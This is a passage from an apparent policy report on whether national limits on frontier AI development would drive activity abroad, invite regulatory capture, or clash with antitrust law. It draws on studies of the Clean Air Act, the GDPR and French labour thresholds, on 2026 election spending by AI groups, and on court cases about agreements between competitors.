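The best-known measurement of relocation comes from a study of the American Clean Air Act. After 1970 the federal government set limits on several air pollutants, and factories that emitted a pollutant faced stricter rules in counties whose air exceeded the limit for it. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared the growth of polluting plants in strict and lenient counties, using 1.75 million plant records from 1967 to 1987. It adjusted for each plant's permanent features, national trends in its industry, and anything that affected all plants in the same county, such as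 a local recession.

Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the lenient ones, equal to 3.4% of all manufacturing jobs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 118,400 to 1,065,200, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the loss uncertain. Greenstone's estimates imply that a pulp and paper mill in a county that was strict for all four pollutants would lose almost 29% of its jobs in five years. He also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but the intervals around both totals include zero.

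These figures do not show how many jobs left the United States, because Greenstone's data do not separate jobs that moved within the country from those that moved abroad or disappeared. If a company moves 100 jobs from a strict county to a lenient one, the gap between the counties grows by 200, since one loses 100 jobs and the other gains 100. If every job had moved this way, about 295,000 would have changed counties and none would have gone abroad. Greenstone doubts that all the losses were such moves, because mills and steelworks are costly to relocate and a lenient county could become strict later.

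Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025) rechecked Greenstone's result in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, using the government's official list of strict areas. Greenstone had inferred each county's status from its pollution readings, but until 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency classified whole regions instead of single counties. With the official list, Cropper and colleagues found that the 1972 classifications had no significant effect on polluting industries' share of jobs or on airborne particle levels. Between 1978 and 1988, however, the strict counties lost about 500,000 jobs relative to the others, and their air became cleaner faster.

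A 1977 law had required large new plants in strict areas to adopt the cleanest technology in use anywhere and to pay for equal cuts in pollution elsewhere. The agency had also reduced the number of counties under strict particle rules from 2,069, about two-thirds of all counties, to 433, which left companies many more places with lenient rules. Because the changes came together, the data can't show which mattered more. In this case, at least, the rules began to move jobs at about the same time as they began to reduce air pollution.

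Studies of trade between countries tend to find smaller effects. The economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that countries that adopt strict environmental rules before others lose some trade, jobs and factories, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses were small compared with the influence of transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers. A firm that moves to another country usually gives up more of these advantages than one that moves to the next county.

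### How a large market can export its rules

Strict rules can also spread. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect", after the state's car exhaust standards. California was too large a market for carmakers to give up, and federal law let other states adopt California's standards, which several did. The effect depends on a large market and a rule that applies to the product itself, wherever it is made. It is stronger when producers that already comply want their rivals held to the same rule, as DuPont did once it supported limits on CFCs.

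The law professor Anu Bradford described a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide without any foreign government requiring it. She argues that this requires a large market, officials who can enforce the rules, strict standards, and customers who cannot move away to escape them. It must also be cheaper for companies to make one version for everyone than a separate one for Europe. For example, Apple changed the charging port on its phones worldwide after the EU required a common type of port.

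Data protection shows the same effect. Johnson reports that some global firms extended their GDPR compliance to customers everywhere, and that foreign firms serving Europeans sometimes complied more fully than European ones. A likely reason is that the largest fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue. Other governments also have a reason to copy the GDPR, because personal data can flow freely from the EU to countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate.

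Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect is unlikely for AI and expect countries to keep separate rules and cooperate selectively. Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, and governments treat AI as a matter of national strategy.

Frontier models do meet one of Bradford's conditions, because training a second model for a single market would be very expensive. A large market could therefore influence training abroad by refusing to admit any model trained without certain precautions. However, a company could still keep the model out of that market and use it in its own laboratories, where the rule would not apply. This is a serious gap in a rule meant to limit development.

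### French firms with 49 employees

Rules can reduce invention without driving firms abroad. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council to represent its staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also create a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses the rise in costs at this threshold to study how regulation affects patenting.

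"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" studies French firms, which face additional labour regulations once they have 50 employees. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. Because firms near the threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons, the paper also tests how firms respond when foreign demand for their exports rises. Firms usually innovate more when this happens, because they can sell the result to more customers. Firms just below the threshold responded much less, as one would expect if they were reluctant to grow past it.

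To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues fitted a growth model to these patterns. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They observed the drop near the threshold directly, but their national estimates depend on the model.

The fall was entirely in patents for small improvements. Patents for radical inventions, identified by later citations or by the novelty of their text, did not decline. Aghion and colleagues argue that a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to take it well beyond it.

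This evidence is about labour law, and its main lesson for technology concerns thresholds. An AI law that applied from a certain amount of training computation would give developers just below that amount a reason to stay there. This effect is an unwanted result of works council rules, but it might be part of the purpose of a safety law, provided that computation is a good measure of danger.

### Europe's data protection law

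The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, directly restricts a technology business, unlike French labour law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Android app store from 2016 to 2019. When the law took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and launches of new apps then fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, which suggests that some of the missing apps would have been valuable to users. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would reduce users' benefit from apps by 32% in the long run.

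A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 the company announced newer technical requirements for apps and began its first large removal of outdated ones. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although the GDPR covers its apps too.

The Apple comparison makes it unlikely that the GDPR caused the whole decline, but it probably caused some of it. Of the 650 German developers Janßen and colleagues surveyed, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had left the business. Nobody has separated the effect of Google's removals from that of the law, so the one-third figure and the estimate of users' losses are both probably too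 high.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares venture capital deals in EU and American start-ups from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% and the sums invested by 13.15%, relative to deals in American start-ups. Deals led by EU investors fell by 12.98% and the sums by 4.50%, but chance could explain both changes. The declines were larger for new companies and for those that depended on data.

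After the General Data Protection Regulation, the probability of a deal that combined American and European investors rose by about 37%, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. Jia and colleagues suggest that a local partner can better judge whether a start-up complies with the law. An earlier study by three of the same economists, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that investment fell mainly after the law took effect in 2018, and much less after it passed in 2016.

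These results, like Greenstone's, count relocated investment twice. If an investor moves a million dollars from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the gap between Europe and America grows by two million. The GDPR covers American firms with European customers, which biases the results in the other direction by making the two groups look more alike. Any other shock to Europe after May 2018 would also count as an effect of the law. Two of the four economists disclose support from Data Catalyst. The direction of the result is credible, since investors can redirect money faster than a company can move a factory, but the percentages are uncertain.

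Johnson's review of GDPR research finds that most studies show harm to firms, while the evidence on innovation is mixed. It also finds that firms collected and used less personal data, which was the law's purpose. The studies measure costs to firms much better than the value of privacy, so they can't show whether the law was worthwhile.

### Rules that redirect invention

Some economists think that strict rules can make regulated firms more inventive. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental standards push firms to find better methods. The strong form of this *Porter hypothesis* holds that the savings from these methods exceed the cost of the rules, while the weak form holds only that the rules steer invention towards what they reward.

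The weak form has more support. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review found that environmental rules lead firms to invent cleaner technology, but the gains do not appear large enough to cover the regulated firms' costs. The French labour rules also steered invention towards labour-saving machines, and the limit on CFCs steered it towards substitutes.

Abiri says a review of 58 studies shows environmental rules "consistently" driving innovation. But the research he cites concerns productivity and competitiveness, and a firm can become more productive without inventing anything. He also credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles with producing Tesla. The requirement probably helped, but one company's success doesn't show how firms usually respond.

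A limit on AI development would therefore probably redirect some research. If developers could proceed only after showing that a model was safe, they would have a reason to invest in methods for showing it. How much they would invest depends on whether such methods are feasible. Chemical companies had begun work on CFC substitutes years before the Montreal Protocol, but AI developers do not yet know how to prove that a highly capable model is safe.

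### Would limits hand the lead to China?

American politicians often oppose AI rules by arguing that China would overtake the United States. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation". Politicians who argue this way assume that Chinese developers would continue at full speed, like firm B in the example where the law covers only firm A.

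The strongest version of this argument applies even if no American company moves. Chinese developers already copy quickly and release many models that anyone can download and run. Customers who care mainly about cost can switch to these models, and American companies such as Airbnb already build on them. A limit in the United States alone would then change who leads without making the technology rarer or safer, and the United States would have less influence over what came next.

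There is good evidence that Chinese developers catch up quickly. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. During that period the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for training their own.

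Abiri draws the opposite conclusion from this evidence. The case for dropping safety rules assumes that a faster country can gain a lasting lead, that rules slow developers substantially, and that being first makes a country safer. If rivals catch up within months, the first assumption fails, and the country has accepted permanent risks for a temporary advantage. When both countries reason this way, each weakens its rules because it expects the other to do so.

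Arbel and Tokson add that AI competition, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, because a country with a better model this year has to compete again next year. They accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy, whereas AI methods spread through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and the models themselves.

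Rapid copying can't settle the argument, because it makes a lead hard to keep but also means a pause could soon lose it. The outcome depends on how long the delay is compared with the lead. If an American developer is six months ahead, and a law makes it wait three months before each new generation while its Chinese rival doesn't have to wait, the lead is gone after two generations. But if half of the rival's progress comes from copying, each three-month wait also slows the rival by a month and a half, and the lead lasts for four generations. A single delay of 60 to 90 days, the range Amodei proposes, would leave most of the lead.

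The argument that there is no finish line is weakest if AI systems can greatly speed up AI research. A small lead could then grow by itself, and slowing down for a few months at the wrong time might matter for years. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to scale usually diminish and that chips and electricity would still limit progress, which is plausible but unproven. Such acceleration would also bring the greatest danger of losing control, which strengthens the case for a limit that covers both countries.

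Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow developers is mixed. He reports that 67% of companies in a pilot of a federal framework for managing AI risk found that it streamlined their reviews, but the framework is voluntary. He also notes that European AI investment grew by 80% in 2024, but most of the duties in the EU's AI Act did not yet apply, so the growth is weak evidence of how much those duties burden developers.

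### China's own rules

Chinese developers also face binding rules, although the argument that regulation drives firms elsewhere tends to assume they do not. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, describes regulations China issued on 25 November 2022 that required providers to label synthetic content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and the rules were soon out of date. New measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require providers to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". According to Abiri, the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, although most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

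These rules show that a government can impose checks before release while its companies remain competitive. They are weaker evidence that China would accept a limit on development. The measures apply to services for the public, so a company can still train a model and use it internally. Chinese officials also dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, which Reuters linked to their wanting to support the technology. China's position paper on global AI governance warns against frameworks that might hold back its AI development.

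Competition with the United States thus appears to have loosened Chinese rules, much as fear of China has loosened American ones. In the two-country example, a government loosens its rules when it expects its neighbour's to be weak, and cross-border harm makes this more likely. A binding agreement could change that expectation if each government could see whether the other was keeping to it, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

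### How far the older statistics reach

Greenstone's factories, the French firms and the European start-ups could keep doing business under the rules at some extra cost. A ban on training models above a certain size would leave a frontier developer no compliant way to do the same work, so its response could be larger than any of these estimates. But the largest AI developers depend on data centres, electricity, advanced chips and specialised staff, which are hard to move quickly.

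The studies also describe averages across thousands of firms. Only a handful of firms develop frontier AI, so one company's decision to move could matter more than the average response of the rest. Most of the studies measure activity that left the regulated place, while the argument about China concerns rivals that are already elsewhere. Testing that argument would require comparing how fast restricted and unrestricted developers advanced after a limit took effect, and none of these studies does that.

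The evidence is more useful for predicting what would move first. Venture investors reacted to the GDPR within months, while large fixed costs tied mills and steelworks to their locations. If a national limit were driving AI development abroad, the earliest sign would probably be companies planning their next data centres elsewhere, well before any existing laboratory closed.

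## Studies of how regulated firms influence the rules

Firms can move abroad to escape an unwelcome rule, but they can also stay and try to change it, or help write it in the first place. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of influence for half a century, and since 2024 several groups have looked for it in AI policy. Critics accuse AI companies of blocking limits and of seeking limits that would shut out their rivals.

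### Why a small group can outbid a large one

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit" (quoted by the legal scholar Dickinson in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

Suppose a rule that keeps out new competitors costs each of 50 million customers $4 a year, or $200 million, and gives three established firms $40 million each. The rule does $80 million more harm than good. But no customer has reason to spend more than $4 fighting it, and each can hope that others will fight it. Each firm can spend $10 million on lobbying and still gain $30 million, and three firms can easily agree on what to ask for.

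Stigler tested whether affected industries influence regulation by studying the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits, and railways wanted low ones. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers had more of them and where railways had less short-distance traffic to lose. But limits were also higher where the roads were better, which is what one would expect if legislatures cared only about the public.

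A limit on AI development would put most of the cost on a few developers and spread the benefit of avoiding a disaster over everyone. Stigler's theory therefore predicts a weak limit or none. Peltzman refined the theory in 1976, arguing that politicians need votes as well as industry support, so they seldom give an industry everything it wants.

### Firms that gain from a strict rule

A rule can raise a firm's costs and still increase its profit. Suppose a large firm makes a product for $6 a unit and many small firms make it for $9. The large firm cannot supply everyone, so the small firms' cost sets the price at $9 and the large firm earns $3 a unit. A new rule adds $3 a unit to the small firms' costs but only $1 to the large firm's, because the large firm can spread the paperwork over more units. If customers keep buying, the price rises to $12 and the large firm earns $5 a unit.

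Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*, after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A rule that added $2 to every firm's cost would leave the large firm's margin at $3, so the large firm gains only because the burden is unequal. Marvel's account of the Factory Act of 1833 and Sacks's complaint about Amodei's plan are both arguments of this type.

A firm that gains from a rule seldom has to argue for it publicly. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. Environmental groups and DuPont formed a similar coalition for limits on CFCs after 1986. A commercial backer's motive is a reason to check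 the details of the rule, which the backer usually understands better than its allies do, but it does not make the moral argument false.

A firm can also gain influence because officials depend on it for facts. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term *information capture* for cases in which well-funded participants gain an advantage over everyone else by submitting so much technical material. Firms can gain influence in these ways without anyone acting in bad faith. An official who asks a company about its unreleased AI model may be unable to check the answer.

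### A test for capture

If every rule that an industry likes counts as capture, the word explains little. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose study of the FDA stresses its reputation, and the policy scholar David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture should provide:

1. an account of the public interest that others can challenge;
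2. evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. evidence that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift.

DuPont's support for the ozone treaty fails the second part because, although the company hoped to profit, the limit also protected the ozone layer. Marvel's account of the Factory Act is weakest on the third part.

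Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a well-designed rule would be worth 10 to the public and having no rule would be worth 0. If lobbying reduces the rule's value to 6, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the rule. If lobbying reduces it to −2, the capture is strong, and repeal would be an improvement. They use "corrosive capture" for industry pressure that weakens regulation, as opposed to pressure for rules that keep competitors out.

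For AI, people disagree about the first part of the test. Someone who puts the hazard from frontier models at 12% a year will see a mild rule as evidence of capture, while someone who puts it at 0.1% may see a strict rule that way.

### Interviews and news reports about AI

The earliest of the AI studies is from 2024, two years before frontier developers began asking for a law to slow them all down. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about whether and how companies were capturing it in the United States. The experts' main worries were that the industry would prevent regulation, weaken it, or make it favour some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels most often:

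| Channel | What the industry does | Experts who named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies, directly or through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influences researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Shapes what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefits from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
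| Media capture | Influences press coverage | 7 |

These numbers count how many experts raised a subject, not how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. Experts on the same subject read the same news and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 15 independent observations would be. Interviews are still good for finding out what to look for, and some interviewees may have seen lobbying that no public record shows.

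In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier research and press coverage to list 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories. They then hand-coded 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all held between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms.

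The most common categories of influence were "narrative capture" and "elusion of law". The first includes claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. The second covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Other examples included companies retaliating against whistleblowers and hiring former officials.

Some of this coding counts conduct as capture without showing that it is. A company that says regulation stifles innovation may believe it, and the French labour law study suggests that the claim is partly right for some rules. A company that breaks copyright law has evaded the rule without changing it. News coverage also favours conflict and misses private meetings that reporters never hear about, so the 249 instances may overstate some mechanisms and understate others. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big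 AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers say they cannot show that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose influence.

Both studies therefore mainly concern the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test, the industry's intentions and actions. Neither follows a rule from first draft to final text to see what lobbying changed.

### What companies write to regulators

When an American agency proposes a rule, it must generally invite comments from the public and consider them. If companies dominate regulators by flooding them with technical information, these comments should show it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, which had drawn 13,698 comments. After they removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to extract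 the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, and those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Individuals cited the least.

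Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other organisations did, as the food industry had in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. Of the 779 organisations, 38 accounted for 55% of self-citations, and of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. That seems right for the version of the theory in which industry overwhelms officials with studies. But counting citations is a poor test of the other version, in which officials depend on facts that only the company has, because a company that describes its own systems has nothing to cite. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press, and Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage there.

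Tran and colleagues also could not measure what the comments achieved, since many of the 40 requests have not led to a rule. The research they review on other industries is mixed. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence over federal rules. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, using more data, found that businesses did have such influence. Alexander Love's study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that when an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited well-funded groups whose advice they rejected, apparently to make their rules easier to defend in court.

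### Campaign money and voters in 2026

The 2026 congressional elections set two large AI-funded groups against each other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Amodei and other advocates of AI safety gave money to Public First, which wants stricter oversight. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm but stipulated that the money could not go towards elections. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

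| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary in New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate, 85% compared with 59%, but this is weak evidence that its spending changed results, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal filings a week before the election and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

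The New York primary was the most expensive contest between the two. Bores, who had led the passage of the state's AI law, lost, but his opponent was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2026). An expert told the magazine that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If legislators elsewhere drop a bill because they fear similar spending against them, election results will not show that effect, and no study of AI has measured it.

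The victory also hurt Leading the Future. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The group supported some candidates who did not share its views, spending more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Voters were hostile to the industry. In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds said AI will do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres. However, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the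 opposition was less national than it sounds (Gardner, 2026, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*).

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Mills reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a panel that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote. Both figures can be right, because a voter can call many issues major but name only one as decisive. A politician who sides with the industry therefore risks annoying most voters but losing few of their votes.

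The ballot results are also indirect evidence about limits on development, because voters complained about electricity bills, water use and the environment. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre may not mind the same models being trained elsewhere.

Strong public feeling reduces the advantage Stigler described, because politicians then risk losing votes. But a group that opposes a new federal limit still needs far fewer supporters in Congress than a group that wants one, since 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills and the president can veto those that pass.

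### Blocking rules or shaping them

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Many opponents called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed the bill, which weakens that claim. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after changes to the text. A supporter might still have hoped to gain an advantage over its rivals, but the bill's duties applied to the largest developers, including any that supported it.

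The experts in Wei and colleagues' study and the articles that Birhane and colleagues coded also mainly describe efforts to weaken or prevent rules. That evidence ends in 2025. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for binding limits on all developers, and officials have accused companies of "moat-digging". As in the two-firm example, the request alone is not enough to show whether the accusation is fair.

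A company can also support regulation in general while opposing particular rules. OpenAI's chief executive called for licensing of powerful models before the US Senate in 2023, but the company lobbied the European Union not to classify its general-purpose models as "high risk". According to CNBC, both campaign groups of 2026 favour some safeguards and differ most over whether a single federal standard should override state laws. A company could truthfully say it had supported a law even if that law was mild and reduced regulation by cancelling stricter state laws. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told Mills's panel that some industry leaders want rules that "don't really do too much".

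The amendments a company asks for are better evidence than its stated position, and so is whether it held that position before it had money at stake.

The fear of capture can also be an argument against any rule at all. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to protect established companies, because those companies have the most at stake and the best lobbyists. He would leave most AI disputes to general law, such as negligence, fraud and contract law. The finding that Europe's data protection law reduced investment most in new companies gives his argument some support.

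But he treats capture as a reason to have no rule, when Carpenter and Moss's distinction shows that a partly captured rule can still be worth having. General law also has the imbalance that Stigler described. A large company can afford a long lawsuit better than most people who sue it, and it can lobby for exemptions from liability. Investors who oppose AI rules also have money at stake, so a warning about capture may itself come from an interested party.

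### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most of the proposals aim to give officials sources of knowledge independent of the companies. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding research independently, requiring more openness about contacts with industry, and giving civil society groups better access to policymakers. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules on conflicts of interest and a clear separation between public bodies and companies. They draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

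None of the AI studies tests whether any of these measures works. Indirect evidence on outside expertise is somewhat encouraging. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Universities and civil society groups already supply more documented evidence than businesses do. However, Love's results suggest that an agency can acknowledge such evidence without acting on it. The effect of industry money is harder to judge, since nobody has clearly shown that drug companies' fees made the FDA careless.

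Another proposal is to have several regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and that AI companies buy regulatory services from one of them. A government could then supervise five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies, and would have more than one source of information about the industry. The paper acknowledges the danger that regulators will help companies cheat to win their business.

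Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system of private governance, partly because he thinks a single government regulator would be slow and politically vulnerable. Companies that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among the private bodies. Companies' choices of regulator under Europe's data protection law give reason for these safeguards.

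Private regulation would be hard to try in frontier AI because there are so few companies. If three private regulators split six developers equally, each would have two customers, and a regulator that refused to certify one of them could lose half its income.

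## Court cases and the 2026 dispute over agreements between competitors

Companies may lawfully lobby together for a limit on their whole industry, even if the limit would make them all richer. But if they agreed to the same limit among themselves, they could face damages claims and criminal charges. In 2026 some frontier developers asked both for a law to slow them all down and for permission to coordinate without one. The second request conflicted with decades of antitrust rulings.

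### Asking together and agreeing together

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they use two tests, which the law firm Holland & Knight sets out in an analysis of AI pacing. Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include price fixing, bid rigging and "naked" limits on output, whose only purpose is to restrict production.

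Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by letting them make a product that none of them could make alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit.

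For a criminal violation, a company can be fined up to $100 million and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors keep criminal charges for clear cases such as price fixing. Customers who win a private lawsuit receive three times what they lost.

Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors that appear to serve the public. In the two-firm table, an agreement to be careful raises each firm's profit from 4 to 6, but an agreement to raise prices could do the same. Nobody can tell from the profits alone whether the firms have avoided a danger or are giving customers less for their money.

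Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law without violating the Sherman Act, even if they want it to hurt a rival. The Supreme Court held this in 1961, when it threw out a case against a group of railways that had campaigned together against the trucking industry and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks.

That protection covers the companies' request, but not other steps they take together to press for it. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They could lawfully have lobbied for the raise, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that their boycott was price fixing and illegal per se, however worthy the cause. By the same reasoning, AI companies could jointly ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, but could not jointly stop training models until Congress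 did so.

A limit that the government imposes is also safe under antitrust law. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted how many raisins growers could sell, because the state had adopted and enforced it. A company can obey a federal speed limit without an agreement with its rivals. Informal encouragement from officials does not give the same protection. Oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Court ruled in 1940 that the companies gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them".

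### A safety defence that failed

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. When the Justice Department sued, the Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, leading to unsafe buildings and bridges.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is unreasonable. An industry that believes this has to ask Congress for an exemption. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since nearly everything people buy can be dangerous if badly made.

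The ruling is the most serious obstacle to an AI pacing pact, because the Court rejected the kind of argument the companies mainly rely on, that competition has become too dangerous. It leaves some room for narrower agreements, since the engineers' ban applied to every project, simple or complex, and the Court accepted that a profession's rules can sometimes promote competition. A shared test for a specific fault would be easier to defend than a general agreement to slow down.

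### Two cases about cleaner cars

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers had agreed to share patents and, according to the complaint, on when to fit new devices, so that none would get ahead. They had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers in 1964, the carmakers found that they could have their own ready for the 1966 models.

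The carmakers settled that autumn without a trial or an admission of guilt. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and required them to license existing patents without royalties. It also restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission standards, a sign that the government distrusted what the industry had been telling officials.

In a similar European case, engineers from Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen met regularly from 2009 to 2014 to discuss systems that remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A larger AdBlue tank allows more cleaning but takes up more space. The companies agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean exhaust more than the law required. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine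 of about €727 million because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on a common AdBlue filler nozzle.

The European Commission had never before treated an agreement about technical development alone as a cartel. Doing so is easier under EU law than under American law because the EU treaty expressly bans agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". This wording closely describes a pacing agreement, although the treaty allows exceptions for agreements that bring enough benefit to consumers.

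In both car cases, the companies slowed down a technology that protected the public, whereas a pacing agreement would slow down one that might endanger it. The cases are still relevant because rivals allowed to agree on the speed of AI research could also agree not to outdo one another on safety. Regulators often learn what is possible from the company that goes furthest. In 1964, California found out what was possible only because firms outside the agreement had built the devices.

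### From an abandoned pledge to a request for a waiver

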